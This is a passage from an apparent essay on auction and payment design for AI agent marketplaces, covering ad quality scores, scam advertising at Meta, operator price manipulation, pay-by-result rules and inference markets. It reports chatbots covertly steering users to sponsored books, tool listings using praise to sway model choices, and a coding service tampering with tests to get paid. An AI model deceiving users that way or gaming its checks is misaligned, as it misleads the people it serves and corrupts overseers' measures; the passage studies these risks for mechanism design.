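A high bid earns a search engine nothing if nobody clicks on the advertisement. Google therefore multiplies each bid by a quality score, ranks advertisers by the result, and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its place. At first the score was Google's estimate of how often people would click on the advertisement.

Suppose one advertiser bids $4 a click and 10% of viewers click its ad, while another bids $10 and 2% click. Multiplying bid by click rate gives the first a score of 40 cents per viewer and the second 20 cents, so the first wins. It needed to bid only $2 to match its rival's score, so it pays $2 a click, and Google collects $200 from 1,000 viewers. If Google had ranked by bid alone, as Yahoo then did, the $10 advertiser would have won at $4 a click, and its 20 clicks would have brought in $80.

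Google estimates click rates from what users do instead of asking advertisers, who would all claim 100%, just as both providers claimed perfect success in the two-provider example. An operator that sees every call to a service could estimate its response times and how often calls fail in the same way. It would have to guess for new providers, but a few trial placements would soon improve the guess.

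This solution works only for what the operator can observe, and clicks are an imperfect measure of quality. An advertisement that promises too much may get more clicks than an honest one. A tool registry that scored listings by how often agents picked them would have the same problem. In Wang's experiments, praise nearly doubled how often GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool. If pick rates were used as quality scores, the tool's provider could add the praise, cut its bid by 45%, and keep its rank.

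Google later added the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's web page to the score. Edelman and colleagues call this version less transparent. It may well be better for users, but an advertiser that pays more than it expected will find it harder to work out why.

### An honest bid from a dishonest seller

Suppose a shop makes a $40 profit on each pair of headphones it sells, and one click in 20 leads to a sale, so a click is worth $2 to the shop. A fraudster advertises similar headphones for $100, also sells to one visitor in 20, and ships nothing, so a click is worth $5 to the fraudster.

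If there is one slot and the auction is truthful, the fraudster bids $5, wins, and pays $2 a click. Over 1,000 clicks, 50 shoppers lose $5,000. The fraudster keeps $3,000 and the search engine gets $2,000. Nobody misreported anything in the auction. VCG would give the same result, because it charges the winner only for losses to other bidders, and the shoppers aren't bidders.

Honest sellers can outbid fraudsters when customers return. If each of the shop's customers comes back to buy twice more, a click is worth $6 to the shop, and it wins the auction. The auction is most likely to favor fraud where customers buy only once or sellers can easily change their names. A provider has much more future business to lose by cheating an agent that calls its service thousands of times than by cheating one on a one-off errand.

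Charging for completed sales instead of clicks wouldn't stop this fraudster, because its customers complete their payments. The operator needs evidence about what happened after the sale, or about the advertiser itself.

### Scam advertising at Meta

Meta sells advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by auction, and its internal documents show how a large operator decides how to use evidence of fraud. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the documents in November 2025, in an article included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, a narrower category, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion of them a day.

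Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If a ban were the only possible response, this threshold would make sense for an operator that considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. Below the threshold, Meta charges suspected scammers more to win an auction, a practice it calls a "penalty bid".

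A penalty of this kind could work well in principle, because a surcharge can account for the harm to users that VCG leaves out. But the size of the surcharge matters a great deal. For example, the headphone auction might include another honest shop that values a click at $1.50. The operator subtracts a surcharge from the fraudster's bid when ranking the bidders and, if the fraudster wins, adds it to the fraudster's price.

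| Surcharge per click | Winner | Operator receives per 1,000 clicks | Shoppers lose to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fraudster | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 | Fraudster | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $2 | Fraudster | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| $4 | Honest shop | $1,500 | $0 |

A surcharge above $3 protects the shoppers, but a smaller one only gives the operator a larger share of the stolen money. An operator that cared only about revenue would choose a surcharge just under $3. Meta's actual penalties seem to have deterred some scams. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that in tests after the program began, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly.

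The documents also show that small advertisers could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked them, and some large ones could collect more than 500. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements tend to see more of them, because Meta's software shows people what they seem to be interested in. Click-based quality scores have the same weakness, except that clicks on a scam can raise its ranking for all users, not just for those who clicked.

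Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was a projection, not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Meta's internal targets were to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

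The best evidence of what Meta could have done comes from its business in China, which Reuters covered the following month. Chinese advertisers, who buy advertisements shown to people abroad, paid Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams, gambling and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

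The episode suggests that Meta could detect much more fraud than it removed. Ten percentage points of $18 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, which is a strong reason for an operator not to search thoroughly for fraud. Better detection software won't help much if the operator loses money whenever it acts on the results.

Outside penalties could change that calculation, but so far they look uncertain. In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In another, it put its revenue from the legally riskier scam advertisements alone at $3.5 billion every six months. After the first Reuters article, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. Rhode Island sued in October 2026. The state alleges that Meta profits from scam advertisements and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

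Private suits against Meta have had mixed results. Three users sued in September, saying that cryptocurrency schemes had cheated them, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). In another case, Facebook users told a federal appeals court that Meta can keep scammers out, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta responds that its terms don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). A California judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In a case about impersonated financial professionals, a judge found Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears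 Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

An agent marketplace would have the same conflict of interest if providers paid for placement. The operator could reduce this conflict by charging users instead, or by paying compensation when an advertised service turns out to be fraudulent. It could also require deposits from providers and audit their claims.

### When the operator changes the price

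Second-price rules also let the operator profit by overstating the second-highest bid, which the winner usually can't see. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives the example of a bidder who offers $100 and has to pay $99, without knowing whether somebody else bid $99 or the auctioneer made it up. It also cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

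The same trick works in the two-provider example, even when everyone knows the success rates. A should receive $5, because its expected value is $9 and B scores 4. An operator that handles the money could tell A that B scored 4.9, pay A $4.10, charge the user $5 and keep 90 cents. A cannot detect this, because it would have received the same payment if B had been slightly cheaper.

The US cases against Google show that a real operator can change its auction without advertisers noticing. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He found that Google had adjusted its auctions to raise the price of text advertisements without telling advertisers. It made the increases gradually so that advertisers would mistake them for ordinary fluctuations.

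One adjustment, called "squashing", raised the runner-up's estimated click rate. In the quality-score example, changing the $10 advertiser's rate from 2% to 3% would raise the winner's price from $2 to $3 a click without any change in bids. This is subtler than inventing a bid, because Google had never published an exact formula that advertisers could hold it to. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions.

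In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in a separate case that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for advertising technology. The case was more about how Google tied its products together than about secret prices, but it also dealt with "last look", an arrangement that had let Google's exchange see the best price from rival exchanges before completing its own auction. Google said it would appeal both rulings.

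Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the operator does best by following the rules, given that it can get away with any deviation that no single bidder would detect. They ask which auctions can be credible, give bidders a dominant strategy, and finish in a single round of sealed bids. Among auctions that maximize the seller's revenue, they prove that none has all three properties, and that each of the standard formats has two:

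| | One round | Truthful bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the operator cannot inflate the price by altering a bid the winner can't see. An ascending auction is also credible, because bidders drop out as the price rises, and an operator that invents a bid to push the price higher risks losing the last real bidder. In a sealed second-price auction, the operator has already seen the top bid, so it can invent a bid just below it without that risk.

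The theorem assumes that the operator communicates with each bidder privately. If everybody could see all the bids, the problem would disappear. The theorem also assumes that the operator's own costs are not secret. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when the seller privately knows its cost, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, while the ascending auction can still work. This result is relevant to marketplaces whose operators also sell their own services.

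An ascending auction is too slow for web advertisements, which a site must choose in milliseconds. An agent hiring a service can usually wait a second or two, and software bidders can complete many rounds in that time. Ascending auctions may therefore suit agents better than they suit web pages or people.

### Credible auctions for services

Many digital services share limited capacity, such as a server that several agents want to use at the same time. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends Akbarpour and Li's result to such markets, where "polymatroidal" describes the mathematical form of the capacity limits. When agents compete for shared capacity, no single-round sealed auction can maximize revenue, make truthful bidding a dominant strategy and be credible all at once.

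Their example has two agents and one server. Each agent could use two units of capacity, but the server has only three. One agent bids $10 a unit and gets two units, and the other bids $5 and gets one. Under VCG, the first agent pays $5 in total, because it takes one unit that would have been worth $5 to the other. If the operator pretends that the other agent bid $6, the first agent pays $6 and does not detect the lie.

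Lovén and colleagues simulated larger markets to see how much an operator could gain. Raising real bids earned the operator only 0.003% to 0.02% of the total value the market created, while adding phantom bids from nonexistent agents earned it about 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither made the market less efficient, since the same agents got the same capacity and paid more for it.

The first figure is small because the simulated markets had 68 or 135 agents, whose bids were close together, and an operator can raise a bid only up to the next one. In the two-agent example, the operator could raise the payment from $5 to almost $10. An agent looking for an unusual service may find only two or three providers, so these percentages probably understate the risk in such cases.

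One remedy is to make the auction public. Each agent tells all the others directly when it drops out of an ascending auction, and the operator must prove its statements about capacity, so everyone can recalculate the result. The list of permitted bidders has to be fixed and checked in advance. In the simulations, the agents rejected every phantom bid when they checked the list and accepted every one when they did not. An open marketplace where anyone can register false identities would not meet this condition. A sealed auction can also be credible in some of these markets if the operator commits to its rules in advance and puts down a deposit that it loses if it breaks them.

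The other remedy is to separate the operator's income from what buyers pay. Buyers pay the server owners through a third party, and the operator receives a fixed fee for each unit delivered. The operator must not own any of the servers or have ties to any of the bidders. It then earns nothing by overcharging. The guarantee fails if the operator gets any share of the payments, however small. With a 10% commission, a $1 overcharge earns the operator 10 cents.

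Most commercial marketplaces take a commission, so strictly speaking they fail this test. The model leaves out the risk of a lawsuit or a leak, and in practice 10 cents may not be worth that risk. A fixed fee is still an easy precaution for a new marketplace.

Neither public bids nor separate payments make listings honest. An operator with a fixed fee earns the same from a good service as from a bad one, as long as it delivers something. Lovén and colleagues also show that a supplier paid a share of its own service's revenue can sometimes gain by understating its capacity, because scarcity raises the price. Neither remedy prevents this.

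### Paid placement in AI assistants

Search engines show advertisements in their own slots, but an assistant can put advertising into its advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much difference this makes. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

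| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page lists them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot shows them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% |

The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of adding labels and a warning to the persuasive chatbot. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the unlabeled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Participants in all the groups were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar, so the persuasion didn't leave them with books they valued less. This may be because the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas real sponsors would include sellers whose products can't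 attract buyers any other way.

These results support a rule that the assistant may display an ad but must not argue for it. By early 2026, the large assistant makers had taken positions at least that strict. In January, OpenAI announced advertising tests in ChatGPT and said the ads would be labeled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them. In February, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Google already sold ads alongside the AI answers in its search engine, but said in January that it had no plans for ads in its Gemini app.

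Users can't verify these promises from their own conversations. But the companies could test them by randomly switching sponsors on and off and publishing whether the recommendations change. An outside auditor with the same access could run the test more convincingly.

A separate advertising slot makes sense only if a person sees it. When an agent buys something by itself, the only thing of value left to sell advertisers is the agent's choice. If an assistant maker auctioned that choice, the headphone fraudster could again outbid the honest shop, and this time no shopper would see the offer before paying.

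## Auctions that pay providers by result

The fraudster in the headphone auction keeps its customers' money whether or not it delivers anything. A marketplace can remove that advantage by making payment depend on the result. This suits services whose results can be checked soon after use, such as making a booking or writing code that has to pass tests.

Withholding payment after a failure isn't enough to make providers report their success rates honestly. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) considers a buyer who asks every provider for its success rate, hires the one that reports the highest, and pays a fixed sum only if the job succeeds. If an attempt costs nothing, every provider claims 100%, because one that fails is no worse off than one that never got the job. The paper's solution is to charge the winner for failing, with the charge set so that only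 the best provider wants the job.

### The payment rule

The buyer has one task, worth V if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Each provider privately knows its chance of success p and its cost c for an attempt. It declares both, truthfully or not. Its declared surplus is V times the declared chance, minus the declared cost. The provider with the highest declared surplus gets the job, as long as that surplus is positive. After the attempt it receives:

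payment = V × result − H

Here the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and H is the runner-up's declared surplus, or zero if no rival declared a positive one. A negative payment means the provider pays the buyer.

The auction in the two-provider example used almost the same formula, but with the winner's stated success rate in place of the result. That is why exaggerating paid. Under the new rule, the winner receives Vp − H on average, where p is its true chance of success. After subtracting its cost, its expected profit is:

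Vp − H − c = (Vp − c) − H

The winner's profit is its true surplus minus H, the highest surplus declared by any rival. A provider's own declaration affects whether it wins, but not how much it earns if it does. An honest provider wins when its true surplus is above H, where winning is profitable, and loses when its true surplus is below H, where winning would lose it money. This holds whatever the rivals declare, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

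In the running example, the task is worth $10. Provider A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of $4, and B succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of $2.

| | Both are honest, A wins | B claims 100% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up's declared surplus | $4 | $5 |
| Winner receives on success | $6 | $5 |
| Winner pays on failure | $4 | $5 |
| Winner's average payment | $5 | $1 |
| Winner's cost | $4 | $2 |
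| Winner's expected profit | $1 | −$1 |
| User's gain, success or failure | $4 | $5 |

Under the old rule, B would have made $3 a task by lying to beat an honest A, but under this one it loses $1. The provider in effect insures the job, so the user gains the same amount whether or not the task succeeds, and even ends up better off after hiring a liar.

The rule gives providers a reason to declare their surplus truthfully, but not the success rate in their listings. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) adapt the rule to choosing among language models in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, and point out that only the declared surplus affects the outcome. At V = $10, A could claim a 100% success rate and a cost of $5, and its declared surplus would still be $5. An operator could fix this by making each provider publish a single success rate and cost that apply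 to tasks of many different values, because only the true pair gives the right surplus at every value. At V = $20, A's false pair gives a surplus of $15 when the true figure is $14, so A would sometimes win jobs at a loss.

A malicious rival can also reduce the winner's profit. If B declares a surplus of $4.90, A still wins, but its expected profit falls from $1 to 10 cents. This costs B nothing as long as it has guessed A's surplus correctly.

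### Hidden effort

Payment by result also discourages a provider from cutting corners after it gets the job. With a flat payment, A gained by secretly doing B's $2 version of the work. With payment by result, that version succeeds 60% of the time and brings in $2 on average, which only covers its cost. A's profit falls from $1 to zero. If A didn't try at all, it would lose $4.

More generally, each extra percentage point of success is worth 10 cents to the provider, which is exactly what it adds to the value of the task. The provider therefore makes every improvement that is worth its cost, even if nobody monitors its work. Porter and colleagues note that for this reason many of their results still hold when providers can fail on purpose.

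Paying by result encourages only effort that shows up in the result. A coding service collects the full $6 if its code passes the tests, even if the code is messy or the service tampered with the tests.

### Who decides whether the task succeeded

In the example, the provider gets $10 more from the user after a success than after a failure. Because either of them can gain $10 by misreporting the result, the user by calling good work a failure and the provider by calling a failure a success, neither should make the final decision on whether the work succeeded.

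A program can decide whether some tasks were done successfully, but for others an operator has to combine several kinds of evidence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) considers a marketplace in which a customer hires a provider to move a live computer system. It proposes tying payment to evidence from outside the provider's report, such as hidden tests, records of what the software did, the customer's acceptance and later audits. It also warns against letting one language model read the offers, choose the provider, judge the work and set the payment. A provider that can influence such a model with its sales copy could also influence how the model judges its work.

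Chen and colleagues analyze auctions in which the evaluator can make mistakes. The operator fixes the evaluator before bidding starts and pays according to its verdict. A provider then does best to base its bid on its chance of passing the evaluation, which may differ from its chance of doing the job.

Suppose the evaluator passes every success but also some failures. This helps B more, because B fails more often. If half of all failures pass, A passes 95% of the time and B 80%, so their apparent surpluses are $5.50 and $6, and B wins even though it bids honestly. B overtakes A once more than a third of failures pass. Chen and colleagues prove that the buyer still won't lose money on average if the evaluator is strict enough, or if the runner-up's surplus is large compared with the errors. They also put an upper limit on the loss from hiring the wrong provider.

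The proof assumes that rivals' bids give a provider no information about its own chance of completing the task. In practice, low bids from everyone else may be a sign that the task is hard. If seeing those bids would change a provider's estimate of that chance by at most five percentage points, the provider can gain at most 50 cents on a $10 task by being dishonest.

### Deposits, risk and the value of the task

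A must pay $4 when it fails, on top of the $4 it has already spent on the attempt. If the operator can't collect such payments, the rule no longer works, because B would again claim 100%, receive $5 for each success and nothing for each failure, and make $1 a task.

The operator therefore needs a deposit from each provider before work begins. A deposit of $2.50 is enough to make B only break even by lying, but other providers could still profit. For example, a provider that succeeds half the time at a cost of 20 cents has a true surplus of $4.80, so it should lose to A. With only $2.50 at risk, it could outbid A with a false claim and make about $1 a task. To deter every provider from lying, the deposit has to cover the full charge for failure, which is the runner-up's surplus.

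Provider A has to set aside $4 per task to earn $1, so with a thousand tasks open it needs $4,000. This is tolerable if tasks settle in seconds, but a small firm whose jobs take a month may not have the money. Chen and colleagues suggest a reserve that each provider funds in advance. Unlike a stake, this reserve also pays out when an honest provider fails through bad luck.

Waiving the charge would not solve the problem. If the operator gave every winner an extra $4 whether it succeeded or failed, A would receive $10 for a success and pay nothing for a failure. The user would be left with nothing, and B could make $3 a task by claiming a 100% success rate.

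The proof also assumes that providers care only about their average profit. A makes $2 on each success and loses $8 on each failure. It has about a 7% chance of losing money over ten tasks and a negligible chance over a thousand. Payment by result therefore suits frequent small jobs better than rare large ones. A cautious provider facing a single $10,000 task might stay away, or declare more than its true cost to cover the risk.

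Finally, the rule depends on what the task is worth to the user, and users have a reason to understate this. If the user declares $8 instead of $10, A still wins, and the user's expected gain rises from $4 to $4.60. Providers still do best by being honest, because the proof holds for any value the operator announces. But if the user declares less than about $6.67, the job goes to B, the worse choice.

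Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution. When one buyer and one seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary scheme can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens unless an outsider subsidizes it. In their example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and the best possible scheme lets them trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents. An operator can avoid some of this trouble by setting standard values for common tasks, but this will sometimes select the wrong provider for a particular user.

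### Tasks that depend on each other

Agents often need several services for one job, and the guarantees are weaker in that case. Porter and colleagues give the example of a buyer who gains $3 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Two providers can each do one of the tasks perfectly at no cost, and neither can affordably do the other's. Without either provider the buyer gets nothing, so the rule pays each of them the full $3, and the buyer loses $3 after paying $6 in total. They prove that when the value of tasks depends on their combination, any rule that always picks the best providers and makes honesty a dominant strategy will sometimes cost either the buyer or a provider money on average.

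The problem gets worse when one task can't start until another has finished. In one of the paper's examples, the provider handling the second half of a job receives $18 if the whole job succeeds and pays $2 if it doesn't, even if the first provider failed before the second could begin. If the first provider has lied about its abilities, the second does better by pretending it can't do the work. With dependent tasks like these, honesty is a provider's best strategy only if the other providers are honest too.

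Deliberate failure also becomes harder to prevent. In *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt describe a plan in which one provider's step must follow another's. A standard auction pays the second provider $2 based on the plan, and its step costs $1, so it earns more by taking the money and doing nothing. They prove that even if the operator detects every such failure, no rule can both choose the best plan and make honesty a dominant strategy. Their alternative charges a provider that fails a fine larger than what it could have gained, and compensates the others. But it is designed only for deliberate failures, and they concede that an operator can't tell those from accidents.

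Porter and colleagues offer a solution if the buyer can verify costs after the work is done. The buyer reimburses each provider's actual cost and adds a small share of the total surplus as a bonus. This removes most of the risk to providers and leaves the buyer with nearly all of the gain. However, if the share is 1%, a provider loses only one cent for each dollar it wastes. It may be simpler to hire one provider for the entire job, pay it by the final result, and let it choose its own subcontractors.

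### Scoring auctions and purchases of data

Payment by result is one of several ways to buy quality as well as a low price. Another is the scoring auction, which Yeon-Koo Che analyzed in 1993. Each supplier offers a price and a level of quality, and the buyer ranks the offers by a published formula. In the second-score version, the winner must deliver a price and quality that together match the runner-up's score. Che also found that a buyer can keep more of the gain by giving quality less weight than it is worth, because this makes the most efficient suppliers compete harder.

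In Che's model, the buyer can hold the winner to the quality it promised. This is realistic for a file-size limit or a response time, which an operator can check directly. It is much less realistic for a success rate, because a single failure doesn't prove that a provider lied when it claimed 90%. The auction that B won by claiming 100% was a scoring auction without this enforcement.

In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) add enforcement to the purchase of data for statistical estimates. Noisier data has higher variance, so the buyer needs more of it to reach the same accuracy. Each seller states a price per sample and the variance of its data. The buyer picks the seller with the lowest price times variance, and pays it enough that a given level of accuracy costs the same as it would from the runner-up.

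For example, suppose seller 1's samples cost it $1 each and have a variance of 4, which gives it a score of 4, and seller 2 scores 6. If seller 1 is honest, it wins and receives $1.50 per sample. With a suitable weight on accuracy, the buyer orders 40 samples and pays $60, so seller 1 makes a $20 profit. If seller 1 claims a variance of 2, the price doubles to $3 and the order halves to 20 samples. The buyer still pays $60, but seller 1's profit doubles to $40 and the buyer gets half the data.

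The remedy is to measure the variance of the delivered data and pay nothing if it is higher than the seller claimed. With a perfect measurement, the false claim costs seller 1 the $20 it spent on samples, and honesty is a dominant strategy. But a measurement from 20 or 40 samples is imprecise, and a buyer who simply compared the measured variance with the claim would reject an honest seller about half the time.

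Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test that rejects only clear exaggerations. They prove that a seller then does nearly as well as possible by slightly understating its quality and adding a small markup for the risk of rejection. Both adjustments shrink towards zero as orders grow.

This scheme doesn't require the seller to pay anything in, which makes it easier to run than Porter's rule. The threat of not being paid works because real data costs money to produce, so it should work less well against a seller who can generate fake samples for almost nothing.

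### Using other buyers' experience

All these rules start from the provider's own estimate of its quality. In 2004, Rajdeep Dash, Sarvapali Ramchurn and Nicholas Jennings proposed starting from buyers' experience instead. Each buyer reports how often a provider succeeded on its tasks, and the mechanism combines the reports into a measure of trust that it uses to assign new tasks. They designed the payments so that buyers do best by reporting truthfully.

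Ramchurn and colleagues extended the idea in 2009 to buyers who disagree about what counts as success. For example, a fast but rough translation may satisfy one customer but not another. Finding the best assignment then becomes a hard combinatorial problem, and solving it could take too long for an agent that only needs a weather forecast.

Pooling helps most when a provider doesn't know its own success rate with a particular kind of customer. It can't help a provider with no record, whereas payment by result works from the first job.

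### Payment per action in advertising

In advertising, payment by result is called payment per action. An advertiser can pay only when a customer does something useful, such as buying a product or signing up for a newsletter, instead of paying per click. The search engine usually relies on the advertiser to report these actions.

An advertiser that hides half of its sales pays half as much, at least at first. But if the search engine ranks advertisers by their bid times their measured rate of sales, hiding those sales also halves the advertiser's rank score. The advertiser then has to double its bid to keep its place, which brings its total payment back to the original amount. Hiding sales therefore saves money mainly while the search engine's estimate is out of date, or for an advertiser that keeps changing its name. The same check could deter users from falsely reporting failures, because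 a provider could charge more to users whose jobs seem to fail unusually often.

In 2009, Nikhil Agarwal, Susan Athey and David Yang described a subtler problem they call skewed bidding, which can arise when advertisers bid on several actions at once. Suppose the search engine estimates that 5% of clicks lead to a sign-up and 5% to a purchase, but the advertiser knows the true figures are 2% and 8%. If the advertiser bids $20 for each action, its expected payment is $2 a click under either set of figures. If it bids $40 for a sign-up and nothing for a purchase, the search engine still ranks it as a $2 bidder, but the advertiser pays an average of only 80 cents a click. It reports every action honestly and profits only from the search engine's wrong estimates.

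An agent marketplace would face the same problem if it paid separately for speed, accuracy and completeness, and ranked providers by its own forecasts of each. Paying for one overall result avoids the problem, though many jobs don't have a single result to pay for.

### Designs for routing work among agents

Several designs from 2026 apply auctions to agents, but few have providers report their quality. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matches many requests to many agents at once. The abstract claims truthful reporting of capabilities, but the proof covers only the customers and assumes that agents report their costs honestly. The system predicts each agent's speed, cost and accuracy from its past work, so agents don't report a success rate that they could exaggerate. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) also proves that buyers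 bid truthfully, but that guarantee can fail when services share components in overlapping ways.

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses dishonesty by providers, but only about their costs. The operator measures how much work each model does, and the provider reports what a unit of that work costs it. The design minimizes the user's expected payment while keeping those reports truthful, provided the operator knows roughly how costs vary across providers.

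*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) has agents buy and sell a job in second-price auctions as it moves from one step to the next. Truthful bidding depends on the assumption that each agent considers only the current sale, but a firm that expects to face the same rivals again has reasons to consider later sales too.

An operator that sees thousands of similar jobs can sensibly measure providers' quality instead of asking them about it. Providers' own estimates are more useful on unusual jobs, if the providers know how well they will do.

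### Whether providers know their own success rates

Even an honest provider can misjudge how likely it is to succeed. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict whether they could fix real software bugs in 93 tasks with automatic tests. The models had similar pass rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both passed 81% of the tasks, though Gemini had predicted 93% and GPT-5.2 had predicted 63%. The models also greatly underestimated how much text they would process, which determines their cost.

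Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated bids from these predictions and simulated an auction with a penalty for failure. GPT-5.2 won only 5% of the time and earned less than a cent per task. It would have earned 39 cents per task if it had predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 85% of the time and earned the most. Showing the models their records on other tasks made the predictions noticeably better but left profits almost unchanged, because the models still couldn't predict which tasks they would fail.

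Under Porter's rule, a provider that overestimates its chance of success by 12 points on a $10 task inflates its declared surplus by $1.20. The winner will often be the provider that overestimates itself most. That provider pays for its mistake, so it should learn to bid lower. An underconfident provider rarely wins a job, so it doesn't get the feedback it needs to correct its estimates. Newer models may predict their own success better, and a company can estimate its chance of success from its own records instead of asking the model.

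### Language models as bidders

An auction that rewards honest bidding also needs bidders who respond by bidding honestly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction in which three agents bid for one item, and counted how often the winner bid exactly what the item was worth to it. The model llama-3.1-8b-instant did so in 1 of 30 trials, while llama-4-scout did so in all 30.

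The contrast is less alarming than it sounds, because the smaller model's errors did not change who won in the standard setup. The bidders valued the item at $40, $65 and $90, and the $90 bidder won every time, with bids from $75 to $100. Errors this small affect the outcome only if a rival's bid falls between the bidder's true value and its actual bid. That would happen often in a market with closely matched providers, and the test covered only two fairly weak models.

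In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions where each bidder's value was between $0 and $49. In a sealed second-price auction, all four bid too low on average, and some bids were off by $10 to $20. They did better in an ascending auction, where each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in.

| Average bid minus true value | Sealed bid | Ascending price |
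|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Explaining to the models why honest bidding is safe also helped, but telling them to think about their opponents' beliefs made them bid worse overall. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and report that more capable models already bid almost truthfully.

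In both experiments, agents were buying an item, a simpler task than declaring a success rate and accepting a charge for failure. A provider can avoid the problem by computing its bid with a formula instead of having a language model choose the bid.

An operator could also run Porter's rule as an ascending auction. The operator would ask each provider whether it wants the job if it receives $10 minus H on success and pays H on failure, starting with H at zero and raising it until one provider is left. B would drop out when H reached $4, and A would get the job on the same terms as before. Each provider would judge one contract at a time and would never need to state a success rate.

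## Markets for model inference: testing what providers say they run

Agents also buy inference, paying a company to run a trained model on a request. Payment by result rarely works because most answers have no automatic test of success. Buyers instead pay for each token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one, and rely on the provider's claim about which model produced it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same model. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026, *Token Arena*) measured 19 endpoints (separate offers, each with its own address) for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Prices ranged from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens, and speeds from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%.

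Much of the accuracy gap came from differences in precision, the number of bits a provider uses to store each model weight. Fewer bits make a model cheaper to run. The six endpoints that used 8 bits instead of 16 scored an average of nine points lower on AIME. Their providers labeled them "FP8" or gave them names like "Turbo", so a well-informed buyer could choose to accept lower accuracy for a lower price.

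Software called a router usually picks the provider. It can filter endpoints by speed and stated precision. By default, OpenRouter, a large routing service, spreads requests across providers but strongly favors low prices. This rewards misreporting through model substitution, in which a provider runs a cheaper model than it advertises, and overbilling, in which it charges for more tokens than the model produced.

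Suppose running the advertised model costs 40 cents per million tokens and an honest provider charges 50. A rival secretly sends 30% of its requests to a model that costs 10 cents, so its average cost is 31 cents. It can charge 45, earn 14 cents instead of the honest provider's 10, and get more of the router's traffic.

### Tests for model substitution

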